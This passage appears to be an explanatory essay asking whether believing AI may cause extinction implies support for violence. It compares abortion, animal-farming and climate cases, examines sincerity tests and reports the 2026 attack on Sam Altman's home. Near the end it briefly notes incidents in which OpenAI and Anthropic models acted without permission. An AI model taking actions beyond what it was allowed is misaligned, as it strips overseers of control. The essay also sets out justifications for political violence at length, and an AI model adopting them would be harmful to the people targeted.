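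The principle seems more plausible when lives are at stake, since people may defend themselves when the police can't arrive in time. But even then, the private act has to achieve what the state's act would have achieved. An airstrike under a worldwide ban would remove the last data centre still doing forbidden work, while a firebomb today would damage one building and leave all the others running. The reasons for the airstrike therefore don't apply to the firebomb, and the critic still has to show that the firebomb would lower the risk and that the attacker is entitled to decide for everyone.

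The distinction would be hardest to maintain if a ban already existed, one country openly defied it, and the other governments failed to enforce it. The rule would be public, and the violator would have had fair warning. With every other project closed, no competitor would be ready to take over the work, so an individual who stopped the last one might lower the risk. But the governments might have held back because they had better information or were close to a settlement, and a saboteur could start the war they were trying to avoid.

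## How has the same argument fared for abortion, animal farming and climate change?

Opponents of abortion have argued for decades about what individuals may do when a government refuses to stop what they regard as mass killing. Animal and climate campaigners have had much the same argument. Critics have told all three groups that they would support violence if they really believed what they say.

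After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, the writer Andy Masley urged people to be careful how they describe particular individuals, and drew a parallel with how people talk about abortion, according to *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. A critic replied to one of Masley's posts that assassination is "clearly justified" if Altman will probably cause human extinction. Anyone who agrees should be ready to tell the millions of people who believe abortion is murder that their belief justifies assassination too.

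### Abortion and the case of Paul Hill

Most people think they may use force to save a child from a murderer if nothing gentler would work. If a fetus has the same right to life as a child, it seems to follow that people may use force against doctors who perform abortions. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Abortion and Killing in Defense of Others* (2015) accepts this reasoning and argues that there are "very strong presumptive grounds" for killing the doctors if abortion is as bad as murdering a five-year-old and no effective non-lethal method would stop it. On this view, people who call anti-abortion attackers insane should instead argue about the moral status of the fetus.

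Paul Hill, a former Presbyterian minister, acted on the argument. On 29 July 1994, outside a clinic in Pensacola, Florida, he shot and killed John Britton, a doctor who performed abortions there, and James Barrett, a volunteer escorting him. Hill also wounded Barrett's wife, June. According to the Supreme Court of Florida in *Hill v. State* (1996), he said when police arrested him that "at least there will be no more babies killed there today".

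Hill wanted to plead that he had acted in defence of others. His brief, *In Defense of Another* (1995), argued that he could have used deadly force to stop Britton from killing him, and could therefore use it to stop Britton from killing the fetuses. Protesters in Pensacola had already tried pickets and blockades, but the brief said that these arguably "delay more deaths than they prevent". As evidence that the shooting had worked, it said that the children due to die "survived that day". But a woman who missed an appointment on Friday could make another, so the shooting may also have delayed more deaths than it prevented.

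The trial judge refused to let Hill use this defence, and the state supreme court agreed. Abortion was legal, so it did not count in law as a harm that anyone could use force to prevent. People who think the law permits murder would not accept that as an answer to the moral question.

Hill had adapted his brief from an article that Michael Hirsh wrote as a law student in defence of Michael Griffin, who had killed another Pensacola doctor in March 1993. Hirsh predicted that allowing the defence would not lead other people to shoot doctors, because the consequences of being wrong were too severe and the events in Pensacola were unique. The law review with his article came back from the printer the week after Hill's attack.

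### How opponents of abortion answered him

In December 1994 the religious magazine First Things published *Killing Abortionists*, a set of replies to Hill from 17 opponents of abortion, including Alvare and Arkes. They mostly agreed with him that abortion kills innocent human beings, but disagreed with one another about where his argument went wrong.

Several of them appealed to a moral constraint. Cardinal John O'Connor, the archbishop of New York, said Christian teaching permits defensive force that kills as a side effect but forbids anyone to intend the death, as Hill plainly had. The philosopher Jeremy Williams thinks this rule permits too much. In *On Anti-Abortion Violence* (2022), he points out that it would not forbid an attack by a bomber who wants only to destroy a clinic's equipment, foreseeing but not intending a guard's death.

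Other contributors denied that Hill had legitimate authority. Richard Land, of the Southern Baptist Convention, wrote that only governments may use premeditated deadly force. Ronald Sider and Keith Pavlischek added that even John Calvin allowed lesser officials, but never private citizens, to resist some tyrants. Hill held no office, and his own church had expelled him. Time's *Why Not Kill the Baby Killers?* similarly suggested that someone who believes abortion is murder might reasonably reject the killings "because America is not Nazi Germany".

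Williams objects that a rule against vigilantes would still allow attacks that a government authorises. He asks readers to imagine a state that bans abortion and then licenses violence against doctors who perform it secretly. Most opponents of abortion would find that implication embarrassing. Yudkowsky accepts the equivalent implication for AI, since he wants governments to be willing to destroy a forbidden data centre. He can therefore appeal to legitimate authority without having to explain this implication away.

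Bernard Nathanson, a doctor, came closer to Hill's position. He would have accepted lethal force if Hill had caught Britton beginning an abortion and Britton had refused to stop. But he objected that Hill had acted as judge and executioner while opponents of abortion could still go to court, lobby legislatures and protest in the streets. Nathanson contrasted him with the two Czechs who killed the Nazi official Reinhard Heydrich in 1942, when no lawful protest was possible.

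Nathanson was right that the courts were still an option. In 2022, 28 years after Hill's attack, the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had made abortion a constitutional right. But someone who expects superintelligence in five years can't wait that long. Nathanson's exception for catching a doctor in the act is also little use against a superintelligence that nobody could stop once it existed.

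### Another doctor will take the money

Frederica Mathewes-Green, another contributor, denied the premise that violence would be effective. She wrote that the woman who wants an abortion "drives the whole machine", so if someone shoots her doctor, she will pay another. Yudkowsky says much the same about AI researchers. Francis Canavan, a Jesuit political scientist, thought attacks saved very few babies and greatly set back the effort to persuade the public. The journalist Nat Hentoff believed the killings had increased the number of abortions by leading the state to give clinics more support.

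Williams is unconvinced and replies that if women drive abortion, Mathewes-Green has to explain why nobody may use force against them. He also argues that the supply of doctors is limited and that fear might persuade some of them to stop. If isolated attacks fail, he adds, that may only suggest that a larger campaign is necessary. But he cites a study which found that violence against American clinics had a negligible long-term effect on the number of abortions.

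His point about scale matters for AI too, since a critic could say that a thousand firebombs might achieve something even if one achieves nothing. But a campaign against AI would have to succeed everywhere, while opponents of abortion could succeed within one region if its clinics closed and women found it hard to travel.

### The Nazi comparison

Replying in First Things, Hadley Arkes, a professor of jurisprudence, asked whether newspapers would have written about "religious zealots" if a band of Jews had killed executioners on their way to work at Auschwitz. He thought Hill's killing of the doctor and the doctor's own work could not stand "on the same moral plane". But he declined to endorse what Hill did, because the public would see only lawless killing and others might take an endorsement as permission.

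A reader complained in First Things' *March Letters* (1995) that the contributors were in no position to condemn Hill, whom the reader called "an extension of themselves". The complaint is unfair to O'Connor, who believed nobody may aim to kill. It is harder for Arkes to answer, because his reasons for restraint depend heavily on how other people would react.

Kershnar (2021), in *The Strong Pro-Life Position Is Committed to the Nazi-Worker Analogy*, develops the comparison by imagining a resistance group that shoots a death-camp worker half a mile from the camp, though German law forbids it. If that killing is permissible, an attack can be permissible even when the victims are not present and the law prohibits it.

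Williams imagines a country where lightly guarded camps kill thousands of unwanted children under sedation and peaceful protest has failed to stop them. He thinks hardly anyone would forbid a resistance group from closing the camps by force. He concludes that people who give a fetus the moral status of a child can condemn violence against clinics only if they accept an extreme pacifism that forbids even non-lethal force, by governments as well as individuals. Since he finds violence against clinics abhorrent, he takes this as a reason to reject their view of the fetus.

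Some philosophers have answered by denying that the doctors are liable to be killed. A pregnant woman keeps the fetus alive with her own body, so Hershenov and Reed (2021) compare abortion to letting someone who needs your help die. They argue that if someone kills to avoid giving that kind of help, nobody may kill them for it. *Against Anti-Abortion Violence*, a reply to Williams, likewise objects that his camps leave out the risks and burdens of pregnancy. Neither reply would apply to AI developers, because they are being asked only to stop building something, not to keep another person alive with their bodies.

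### Animal farming

Farmers kill more than 80 billion land animals a year. If a pig has a right to life similar to a person's, the argument for defensive violence seems to apply to farms too. In "Animal Rights Pacifism" (2021), Blake Hereth uses the name "Militancy Objection" for the objection that animal rights would permit people to kill ranchers and zookeepers. Hereth accepts animal rights but avoids this implication by defending pacifism, so the reply relies on a moral constraint against killing anybody.

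Tom Regan, the philosopher who wrote *The Case for Animal Rights*, accepted in a 2004 essay that people may use violence to defend the innocent if they use no more force than they need and have exhausted the nonviolent alternatives. He thought the animal movement had not exhausted them. He therefore rejected the equivalent of premise 3 in the AI argument, that no peaceful option would do as well.

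The philosopher Steven Best defends sabotage as "extensional self-defense", arguing that humans may act for animals because animals can't organise their own defence. Activists who are told they have no authority to act can reply that animals can't appoint a representative or vote for a better law. But the same is true of a fetus, so anyone who accepts this reply has to explain why Hill could not have used it.

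Many people who campaign against factory farms don't think a pig's life matters as much as a farmer's, so they can hold that killing a farmer would be disproportionate even if factory farming is a terrible wrong. People who expect AI to cause human extinction can't make this argument, because the lives at risk are human.

It is also hard to say who is liable to force, because farmers raise animals for customers, and most people eat meat. If paying for the killing makes someone liable, then nearly everyone the activists know is liable.

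The law professor Sherry Colb, who wrote a book with Michael Dorf comparing the pro-life and animal rights movements, condemns attacks in support of either. In *Why Pro-Life and Pro-Animal Violence Are Immoral* (Verdict, 2015), she allows that people who attacked abortion providers "almost certainly" thought they were acting morally. That is probably also true of most people who attack laboratories or farms, but believing an attack is moral doesn't justify it.

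### Climate change

The novelist John Lanchester wrote in 2007 that it was "strange and striking" that climate activists had not committed terrorism, given how strongly they felt. The Swedish writer Andreas Malm calls this "Lanchester's paradox" in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), and uses it to criticize the movement. He argues that years of peaceful marches have failed to stop companies from building equipment that will burn fossil fuels for decades. He says that damaging such equipment would make investors see new projects as risky and put pressure on governments to prohibit them.

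Malm also argues that campaigners have a sanitised picture of history. The British suffragettes burned buildings, and opponents of apartheid in South Africa turned to sabotage. But he rules out attacks on people on moral grounds, although he believes that climate change will kill enormous numbers of people. So even the best-known advocate of sabotage accepts only part of the inference.

Malm's critics mostly dispute the premise that sabotage is effective. James Wilt, a journalist sympathetic to militant tactics, complained in Canadian Dimension in 2021 that Malm ignored the consequences, including what governments do to saboteurs and their movements. Arridge's argument about the liability of fossil-fuel companies, described earlier, helps Malm's supporters somewhat but doesn't settle this dispute.

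Malm and Yudkowsky both think voluntary restraint by companies has failed, and both want governments to ban the activity they consider dangerous. Malm thinks sabotage would make a ban more likely, while Yudkowsky thinks violence would make one less likely. Each could be right about his own cause. Governments already know how to replace coal, and many have promised to do so, so investors frightened by sabotage may be able to put their money elsewhere. AI companies, however, have no safer product that would give them the same lead over their rivals.

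### Partial victories

An activist who takes ten hens from a farm has saved those hens, even if the farmer buys more. If a coal plant closes a year early, some coal stays in the ground, even if other plants replace most of its electricity. Similarly, opponents of abortion who persuade one state to ban it might prevent a thousand abortions a year, and Yudkowsky says they could reasonably count that as a solid achievement.

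According to Williams, some doctors perform more than a thousand abortions a year. If one of them stopped working and 95% of his patients went elsewhere, a person who thinks abortion is murder would still believe that at least 50 children had been saved that year. If an AI company were attacked and 95% of its work moved to its rivals, the attack would at most delay superintelligence slightly. It would have saved nobody if superintelligence then killed everyone.

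The premise that violence would work is therefore easier to defend for abortion than for AI, yet nearly all opponents of abortion reject violence. If they can consistently refuse an act that might save 50 of the people they want to protect, someone worried about AI can surely refuse one that would probably save nobody.

By the earlier arithmetic, a naive reasoner might still value a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction far more than 50 lives. The all-or-nothing aim doesn't rule this out, but it makes the benefit almost impossible to observe. The person who took the hens can see that the hens are alive, whereas someone who attacked an AI company couldn't tell whether they had lowered the probability of extinction, and could continue for years without discovering that they had raised it.

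Backlash is also more dangerous to a movement when partial success is worth so little. If an attack on a clinic stops anti-abortion campaigners from passing a law in one state, campaigners in other states can still pass theirs. If attacks on AI companies prevent a treaty, and Yudkowsky is right that only a worldwide ban would work, no smaller success would be enough.

### When the believer is a victim too

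People who expect AI to kill everyone expect to die themselves, while adults who oppose abortion or the slaughter of animals are not in danger from either practice. Climate activists face some danger, but many of the people most at risk live in poorer countries or haven't been born.

This seems to strengthen the case for defence. Mathewes-Green objected to Hill partly because he was not defending his own child. That objection doesn't apply to a parent who expects extinction, because their own child would die too. Hentoff, who rejected "ideological" violence, admitted that he would use force if it were the only way to protect one of his children. People generally think parents may go further for their own children than for strangers, and nobody needs a stranger's consent to defend themselves.

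But the parent may still use only force that would protect the child. If a man is holding a girl underwater, her father may pull the man off her but may not attack the man's employer across town on the theory that this could make drowning less common.

The shared danger also gives the people causing it a reason to stop. A pig farmer will never be treated as his pigs are, and an oil executive may die of old age before the worst of the warming. An AI executive who became convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone would expect his own children to die too. He might carry on because he expected a rival to build it anyway, but a treaty could remove that reason. Peaceful persuasion therefore has an advantage with AI that it lacks in the other three cases, which makes it harder to claim that violence is the only option left.

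### Holding the belief and rejecting the violence

In a 2015 poll that Williams cites, 3% of Americans said that violence to prevent abortions could sometimes be justified, and 89% said it never could. Far more than 3% of Americans think abortion is murder, so most people who believe this evidently do not accept the conclusion Hill drew from it. Shlemon (2015) says in *Pro-Life Killers* that every anti-abortion leader and organisation he knew condemned the 2009 murder of George Tiller, a doctor who performed late abortions.

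Masley's comparison is therefore effective against a critic who respects peaceful opponents of abortion but thinks it makes no sense to have a high extinction estimate and remain peaceful. The critic accepts that people can believe something terrible is happening on an enormous scale and still refuse to kill anyone. To treat AI as an exception, the critic would have to show that violence is more likely to work there, or that moral constraints are weaker. The larger stakes might weaken the constraints for a threshold deontologist, but only if the violence would do some good.

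The comparison doesn't show that opponents of abortion are right about the fetus or that people with high extinction estimates are right about AI, however consistently they reject violence. It also wouldn't persuade Williams, who thinks most opponents of abortion have never found a satisfactory reason for their restraint. He could say the same of people worried about AI, who would then have to identify a premise of the argument that is false for AI. It needn't be the premise that O'Connor or Regan rejected.

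## Does refusing violence show that the belief is insincere or false?

Some critics think that if people with high estimates of extinction risk refuse to commit violence, something must be wrong with their belief. The forum post *If you really believed X, you would do violence about it* completes the argument in its title with "Therefore, not X". Most people who argue this way mean that the speaker doesn't really believe X, but the literal conclusion is that X is false.

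The post's writer finds the argument infuriating. They believe that AI could cause extinction and they aren't violent, so they know from their own case that the argument fails. But other people can't observe the writer's beliefs directly, so they have to judge them partly by what the writer does.

### What conduct can show

People often judge sincerity by conduct, and they are often right to. *No one in my org puts money in their pension* describes a housemate who carried crates of canned food upstairs in early 2020 because people on internet forums had advised stockpiling for the pandemic. The other housemates rolled their eyes, but they could hardly doubt that he took the threat seriously.

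The soup was good evidence because a person who expected a pandemic had an obvious reason to buy it. It would help him if he was right, it was fairly cheap, and it wronged nobody. An act reveals a belief only if the believer also thinks the act would help and is permissible. Someone who expects extinction but thinks a firebomb would be useless or wrong won't throw one, and neither will someone who only pretends to expect it. The absence of firebombs therefore doesn't show whether a person's belief is sincere.

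One commenter on the post about X thinks that if every leading AI company lost all its top executives, the chance of AI development stopping would be below 1%, and a backlash would be more likely than not. Someone with those opinions would have no practical reason for violence even if they were sure that AI was dangerous.

Suppose a listener is 80% confident that a campaigner is sincere, and then learns that the campaigner has never attacked anyone. If half of all sincere believers turned violent and no insincere ones did, the listener's confidence should fall to 67%. If only one sincere believer in 100,000 turned violent, it should fall by less than 0.0002 percentage points. A critic who infers insincerity from nonviolence therefore has to show that sincere believers would probably be violent, and the only argument for that is the disputed claim that a high estimate of extinction risk implies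 support for violence.

Some critics instead say that peaceful believers lack courage. *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* quotes one who wrote that if they believe "all this stuff" and are unwilling to be violent, "it means they are cowards". But a coward can be sincere, just as someone too frightened to run into a burning house can still believe it is on fire.

Mowshowitz thinks the demand for violence is a trap, because people can call believers horrible and say they must be stopped if they support violence, and can ignore them if they refuse. A critic who would dismiss the warning either way isn't testing whether the people giving it are sincere.

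### Pensions and bets

Saving seems a fairer test of sincerity than violence, since anyone may legally stop saving for retirement. *You can't really bet on doom* repeats a story by the psychologist Paul Bloom about a computer science professor at a festival. The professor told the audience that AI had a 99% chance of wiping out humanity in about ten years. Bloom asked him afterwards whether he was saving for his retirement or his children's education. The professor dodged the question, and Bloom suspected that the belief didn't affect how he lived.

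Some people would pass Bloom's test. *No one in my org puts money in their pension* recounts a 2022 conversation in which an AI safety researcher said that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into their pension, because they all doubted they would need it. This is second-hand and concerns one workplace, and several readers replied that they still contributed to their pensions. A participant in *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* was also still saving, but had moved into AI work and donated only to projects that reduce existential risk.

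Saving for retirement is more consistent with a high estimate than Bloom implies. A commenter on *You can't really bet on doom* points out that someone who thinks there is a 95% chance of the universe disappearing should still plan for the other 5%, when they will want their retirement savings. A high estimate is a reason to save less, but being old and penniless is bad enough that most people would still want to save something. The post itself says that people who learn they are dying change their non-medical spending surprisingly little, apart from moderate effects on things like donations and investments, so Bloom's standard would imply that many of them don't believe their doctors.

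An empty pension is also hard to interpret, because people with opposite expectations about AI may both choose not to save. According to Fortune, Elon Musk says saving for retirement is pointless because AI and robotics will end scarcity. *How much money should we be saving for retirement* mentions people who recommend saving more than usual if transformative AI is close. One argument is that shares in AI and chip companies could then soar. Even people with the same expectations may therefore save very different amounts.

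The economists Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan have often challenged pessimists to bet on their beliefs. Cowen suggests betting that some markets will fall or become more volatile. But a pessimist who is right about the danger may bet two years too early and lose the money before the disaster comes, and nobody can collect winnings after extinction.

Caplan and Yudkowsky avoided the second problem by having Caplan, the optimist, pay first. Yudkowsky got $100, and he owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still here in 2030. Ignoring interest, the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of extinction by then above 50%. The sum is too small to show much about how Yudkowsky lives, but he did agree to a bet when offered one he could collect on.

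### What believers have given up

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He left two months before he would have owned any Anthropic shares (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). The company was reportedly preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

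Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still has shares in OpenAI, but they would probably lose value if governments took his warning seriously, so his resignation is hard to explain as a way of making money. Another safety researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had left Anthropic in February to write and study poetry, saying that the "world is in peril", according to Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026).

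Two men went further in September 2025. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Guido Reichstadter was on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters and that Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, had begun a similar protest outside Google DeepMind in London. Reichstadter wrote, "We are in an emergency. Let us act as if this emergency is real." He evidently agrees with the critics that people should act on such a belief. But he was risking his own health, which didn't require him to believe he had a right to hurt anyone else.

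These acts are good evidence of sincerity because few people would go hungry or give up a fortune for a belief they didn't hold. They aren't evidence that the belief is true, since people have also starved themselves for bad causes. Most people with high estimates have done nothing comparable, which may mean only that they doubt such acts would work or are as reluctant as anyone else to suffer.

Yudkowsky draws a comparison with the people who feared nuclear war after 1945, who worked for arms control instead of attacking uranium-mining companies. The comparison suggests that people who sincerely fear a catastrophe don't usually turn to violence. He says the danger was part of how people ordinarily understood the world, and nobody thought they had to prove their belief in it with violence. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually cooperated on much of the arms control system despite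 hating each other, because neither government expected to benefit from a nuclear war.

Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the Manhattan Project, campaigned against nuclear weapons for the rest of his life. He never bombed a laboratory, but it would be bizarre to conclude from this that he wasn't very worried.

A commenter objected to Yudkowsky that countries agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after two shocks, Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis. That is a reason to worry that an AI treaty will come too late, but it doesn't make the early campaigners less sincere. A critic could say that people who expect extinction ought to be more desperate, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. But attacks on mining companies would have been just as useless if everyone had expected the bombs to kill the whole human race.

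### Whom does Andreessen's advice catch?

In a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, the investor Marc Andreessen compared people who build AI while warning about it to Robert Oppenheimer, who agonised over his part in building the atomic bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann is supposed to have told Oppenheimer, "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Andreessen thinks the AI builders are boasting in the same way, and he advises readers to "watch their actions, not their words".

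He was writing about people who are "actually building and funding AI". His advice doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, who wants everyone to stop building superintelligence and isn't building it himself, but it seems to apply to Amodei, who gives a 25% chance of things going very badly and runs one of the leading companies. In 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies kept making AI more powerful.

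Whether a chief executive resigns is in one respect a much better test of his belief in a high extinction risk than whether he uses violence. He can resign without breaking a law or hurting anybody, so a moral objection to violence can't explain why he stays. He could still be sincere if he thinks resigning would do no good.

Many people inside the companies think something like this. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Nolan reports that Marks said they continue because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that the most senior employees are the most concerned. Coxon similarly thinks Anthropic staff understand the danger but believe nobody else will act responsibly. He thinks many people at OpenAI have never fully grasped what is at stake.

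Amodei's excuse that competitors would carry on without him resembles Yudkowsky's argument that the industry would replace anyone it lost. If that argument explains why Yudkowsky doesn't attack an AI company, it can also explain why Amodei doesn't close his. But Amodei's work may hasten the disaster he fears, and he stands to gain a great deal of money and power from believing that somebody has to do it. He may be sincere about the danger and still be fooling himself about his reasons for continuing.

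A better test of company leaders' sincerity is whether they support rules that would also bind their competitors. Someone who builds AI only because others would build it anyway should welcome a law that stops everyone. In April 2026 Mowshowitz complained that Altman said a few companies shouldn't decide the future by themselves but tried to avoid meaningful democratic control when legislators proposed it.

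Evidence from the companies since then is mixed. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. People who feared both AI and losing the race might behave roughly this way.

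Critics can apply the same kind of test to worried people who use AI. One person Mowshowitz quotes mocks "AI doomers" for saying that attacks on researchers don't work while paying AI companies $200 a month. Cancelling a subscription is legal and easy, so this complaint is fairer than asking why they haven't turned to violence. But one cancelled subscription would hardly slow a company, and some people need to use AI to study its dangers or earn a living.

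Andreessen doesn't say that everyone who worries about AI is insincere. He says that some safety researchers are "paid to be doomers", but he compares others to members of a cult who have worked themselves into a frenzy, and people in a frenzy generally believe what they say.

### What a taunt gives away

Some supporters of faster AI development dare its opponents to be violent. One asked a campaigner, "why don't you go bomb a data center?" Yudkowsky thinks these taunts are evidence that violence would fail. People who try to provoke a fight, he argues, usually expect to benefit from it. If the taunters thought violence would hurt AI progress more than it helped them politically, they would be afraid of provoking it. He tells young people who share his fears to ignore what the taunts say and learn from their opponents' willingness to make them.

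But a taunt may only be meant to expose an inconsistency. If a man on a bridge says he can fly and someone beside him says "Go on, then", that person expects him to stay where he is and look foolish, and probably doesn't expect to gain anything from his death. Similarly, someone who thinks that people with high extinction estimates are pretending may dare them to bomb a data centre, feeling sure that nobody will.

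That explanation is less reassuring after the attack on Altman's house, because anyone who kept taunting after it knew that someone might act on the taunts. They may have expected their side to benefit, as Yudkowsky says, but they may also have been careless, or indifferent to what happened to Altman. *Terrorism is bad actually* claims that people who suggest bombing data centres do so in good faith "approximately 0% of the time". Even if that is right, a person can argue in bad faith without planning to profit from an attack.

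Altman's own reaction shows another difficulty with treating taunts as evidence that violence would help the AI companies. After the attack he asked everyone to calm down and "try to have fewer explosions in fewer homes". By the same reasoning, his plea should be evidence that violence would hurt the companies. It isn't, because Altman has good reason not to want his home attacked, whichever side would gain politically. The anonymous people posting taunts are in much less danger.

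Yudkowsky acknowledges that other supporters of AI development objected to the taunts, and says the taunts reflect badly on the people who made them, not on the whole group. Even the worst of those people have no special knowledge of what an attack would do. His argument is a good reason not to take strategic advice from opponents, but the history of violent movements is much better evidence about whether violence works.

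### Can a belief be false because it is dangerous?

Read literally, "Therefore, not X" means that AI won't cause extinction, because believing that it will might lead people to violence. This is an appeal to consequences, the mistake of treating a belief's bad effects as evidence that it is false. Yudkowsky mocks it by imagining laws of physics that prevent anything from coming true if someone could use it to argue for violence.

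If news of an approaching asteroid would cause riots, astronomers would have a reason to check their calculations first and announce it carefully, but the riots wouldn't affect whether the asteroid hit. Mowshowitz quotes a post saying that many critics seem to hold either that a new technology can't possibly threaten humanity's existence, or that nobody is allowed to say so if it does. The second position is about what people should say, so someone could hold it while privately expecting the technology to kill them.

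The accuracy of some forecasts depends on whether people believe them. A healthy bank can fail because its customers expect it to. If belief in AI extinction led to attacks that ruined the chance of a treaty, this dangerous consequence would make extinction more likely and so bring the belief closer to the truth.

The post about X expresses some sympathy for people who reject the idea on sight. It compares their reaction to an immune system, because ideas that incite drastic acts are dangerous and it is sensible to be wary of them. In the post's view, this idea only resembles a dangerous one, since most people who accept the whole set of beliefs about AI don't become violent. Wariness may well protect people from cults, but it doesn't help them predict how a superintelligence would behave.

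Critics could make a better argument. Anyone who is certain that nobody should firebomb an AI company can conclude that at least one of the five premises behind the inference is false, and the forecast of extinction risk might be false.

How far rejecting the conclusion should lower someone's extinction estimate depends on how likely they think the other four premises are. Suppose their estimate is 50%, and they think there is a 1% chance that the other four are all true, whether or not the forecast is. Their estimate should fall only to about 49.7%. If they were 90% sure that all four were true, it should fall to about 9%. To refute the forecast this way, critics would have to be confident of the other four premises, and few critics have tried to defend any of them.

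Even if a high estimate of AI extinction risk did imply support for violence, the wrongness of violence would be an odd reason to think the estimate is false. A ship's officer who reasoned this way would think that if the ship were sinking he would have to throw passengers overboard, that doing so is monstrous, and that the ship therefore isn't sinking. He should look for a leak instead, and if he finds one, he should question his assumption that he would have to throw anyone overboard.

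That assumption is a moral one, and people reject moral claims because of what they imply. If a theory implies that a surgeon should kill a healthy patient for his organs, many philosophers count this against the theory, because our judgements about such cases are part of the evidence for what is right. Some utilitarians reply that these judgements are unreliable, but both sides are arguing about ethics. An extinction estimate is a claim about what will happen, so the evidence for it has to come from how AI works and how people are likely to build and control it.

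The Dossier's complaint about a missing ceiling therefore applies to naive expected-value reasoning, not to the forecast. Someone can give up that reasoning and still think there is a 90% chance that AI will kill everyone.

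## Do high estimates lead people to violence, and who is responsible?

A high extinction estimate doesn't imply support for violence, but it could still lead someone to violence, because people sometimes act on bad arguments. If it did, the people who publish such estimates might share the blame. The clearest case so far is the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, but the lawyers disagree about what caused it.

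### The case against Daniel Moreno-Gama

Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, worked part-time at a pizzeria and attended a community college. Federal prosecutors allege that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. The fire damaged a gate but injured nobody, and police arrested him at the headquarters.

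Police say he was carrying a three-part document, which an FBI agent describes in the sworn statement supporting the federal charges (Villalobos (2026), in *Criminal Complaint*). In the first part he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and he listed other AI executives and investors. The second part discussed "our impending extinction". The third was a letter telling Altman that if he lived, he should take it as "a sign from the divine".

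He also wrote in the document that if he was going to advocate for others to kill, he had to "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) says he asked others to join his movement. He may therefore have expected the attack to work by inspiring more attacks as well as by removing one executive.

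The two federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. The second charge refers to an incendiary device, which federal law classifies as a firearm. When announcing the charges, prosecutors said they would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the defendant meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

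He also faces eight state charges, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. Two are for attempted murder, and The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* identifies the alleged victims as Altman and a security guard. The state charges carry sentences of 19 years to life. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty to them on 5 May.

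His public defender, Diamond Ward, blames "an acute mental health crisis" and calls the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She has said that he is autistic. His parents said that he had never harmed anyone and that they had been trying to get him treatment for recent mental health problems. The San Francisco district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said there was no evidence of such problems and described him as "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be".

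By July the defence was more specific, with Ward saying that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants get treatment instead of ordinary prosecution, but the defence was not pursuing it for the time being. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors would have to show that they had enough evidence for a trial.

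The FBI says the attack was planned, but people with delusions can make plans, so this doesn't rule out psychosis. No one could diagnose psychosis from his fear of extinction alone, since Geoffrey Hinton takes the same danger seriously. Illness and belief may both have contributed. A person losing touch with reality still picks up ideas from the world around him, and if he hadn't become ill, he might have held the same ideas for years without hurting anyone.

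Police have also considered whether he had help. In June they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout for him, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but if somebody did help him, it would be harder to attribute the attack entirely to his illness.

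### What PauseAI and Stop AI had to do with him

None of the 34 messages Moreno-Gama posted on PauseAI's public Discord server explicitly called for violence, according to *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. He had no formal role in the organisation and did not take part in any of its campaigns.

He was more open on Stop AI's server. The journalist Mills (2026) reports in *I Spoke to the Man Accused of Trying to Kill Sam Altman* that he posted there as "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. He asked the group whether talking about violence would get him banned. When one of Mills's colleagues asked him privately what he meant, he said he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs". He was referring to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024.

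Mills interviewed him in January, three months before the attack, so Ward's statement that her client had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" is hard to accept, at least as a full description. Her account of his mental state in April could still be true, because he might have talked about killing for months and become able to attempt it only after his condition worsened.

Posting on a server is also weak evidence that the group running it influenced him. Mowshowitz points out that nobody knows how far PauseAI's rhetoric affected him and how far he sought out PauseAI because of what he already believed. A group with an open forum can't vouch for everyone who joins, but it can respond when a member raises the subject of violence. According to a second-hand account from one person who followed the case, both groups rejected his interest in violence.

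### Sam Kirchner

In November 2025, Stop AI said that one of its founders, Sam Kirchner, had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money. It also said he had renounced nonviolence, and that members feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. The group expelled him and told the police. On 21 November, members found his home unlocked and could not find him, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices.

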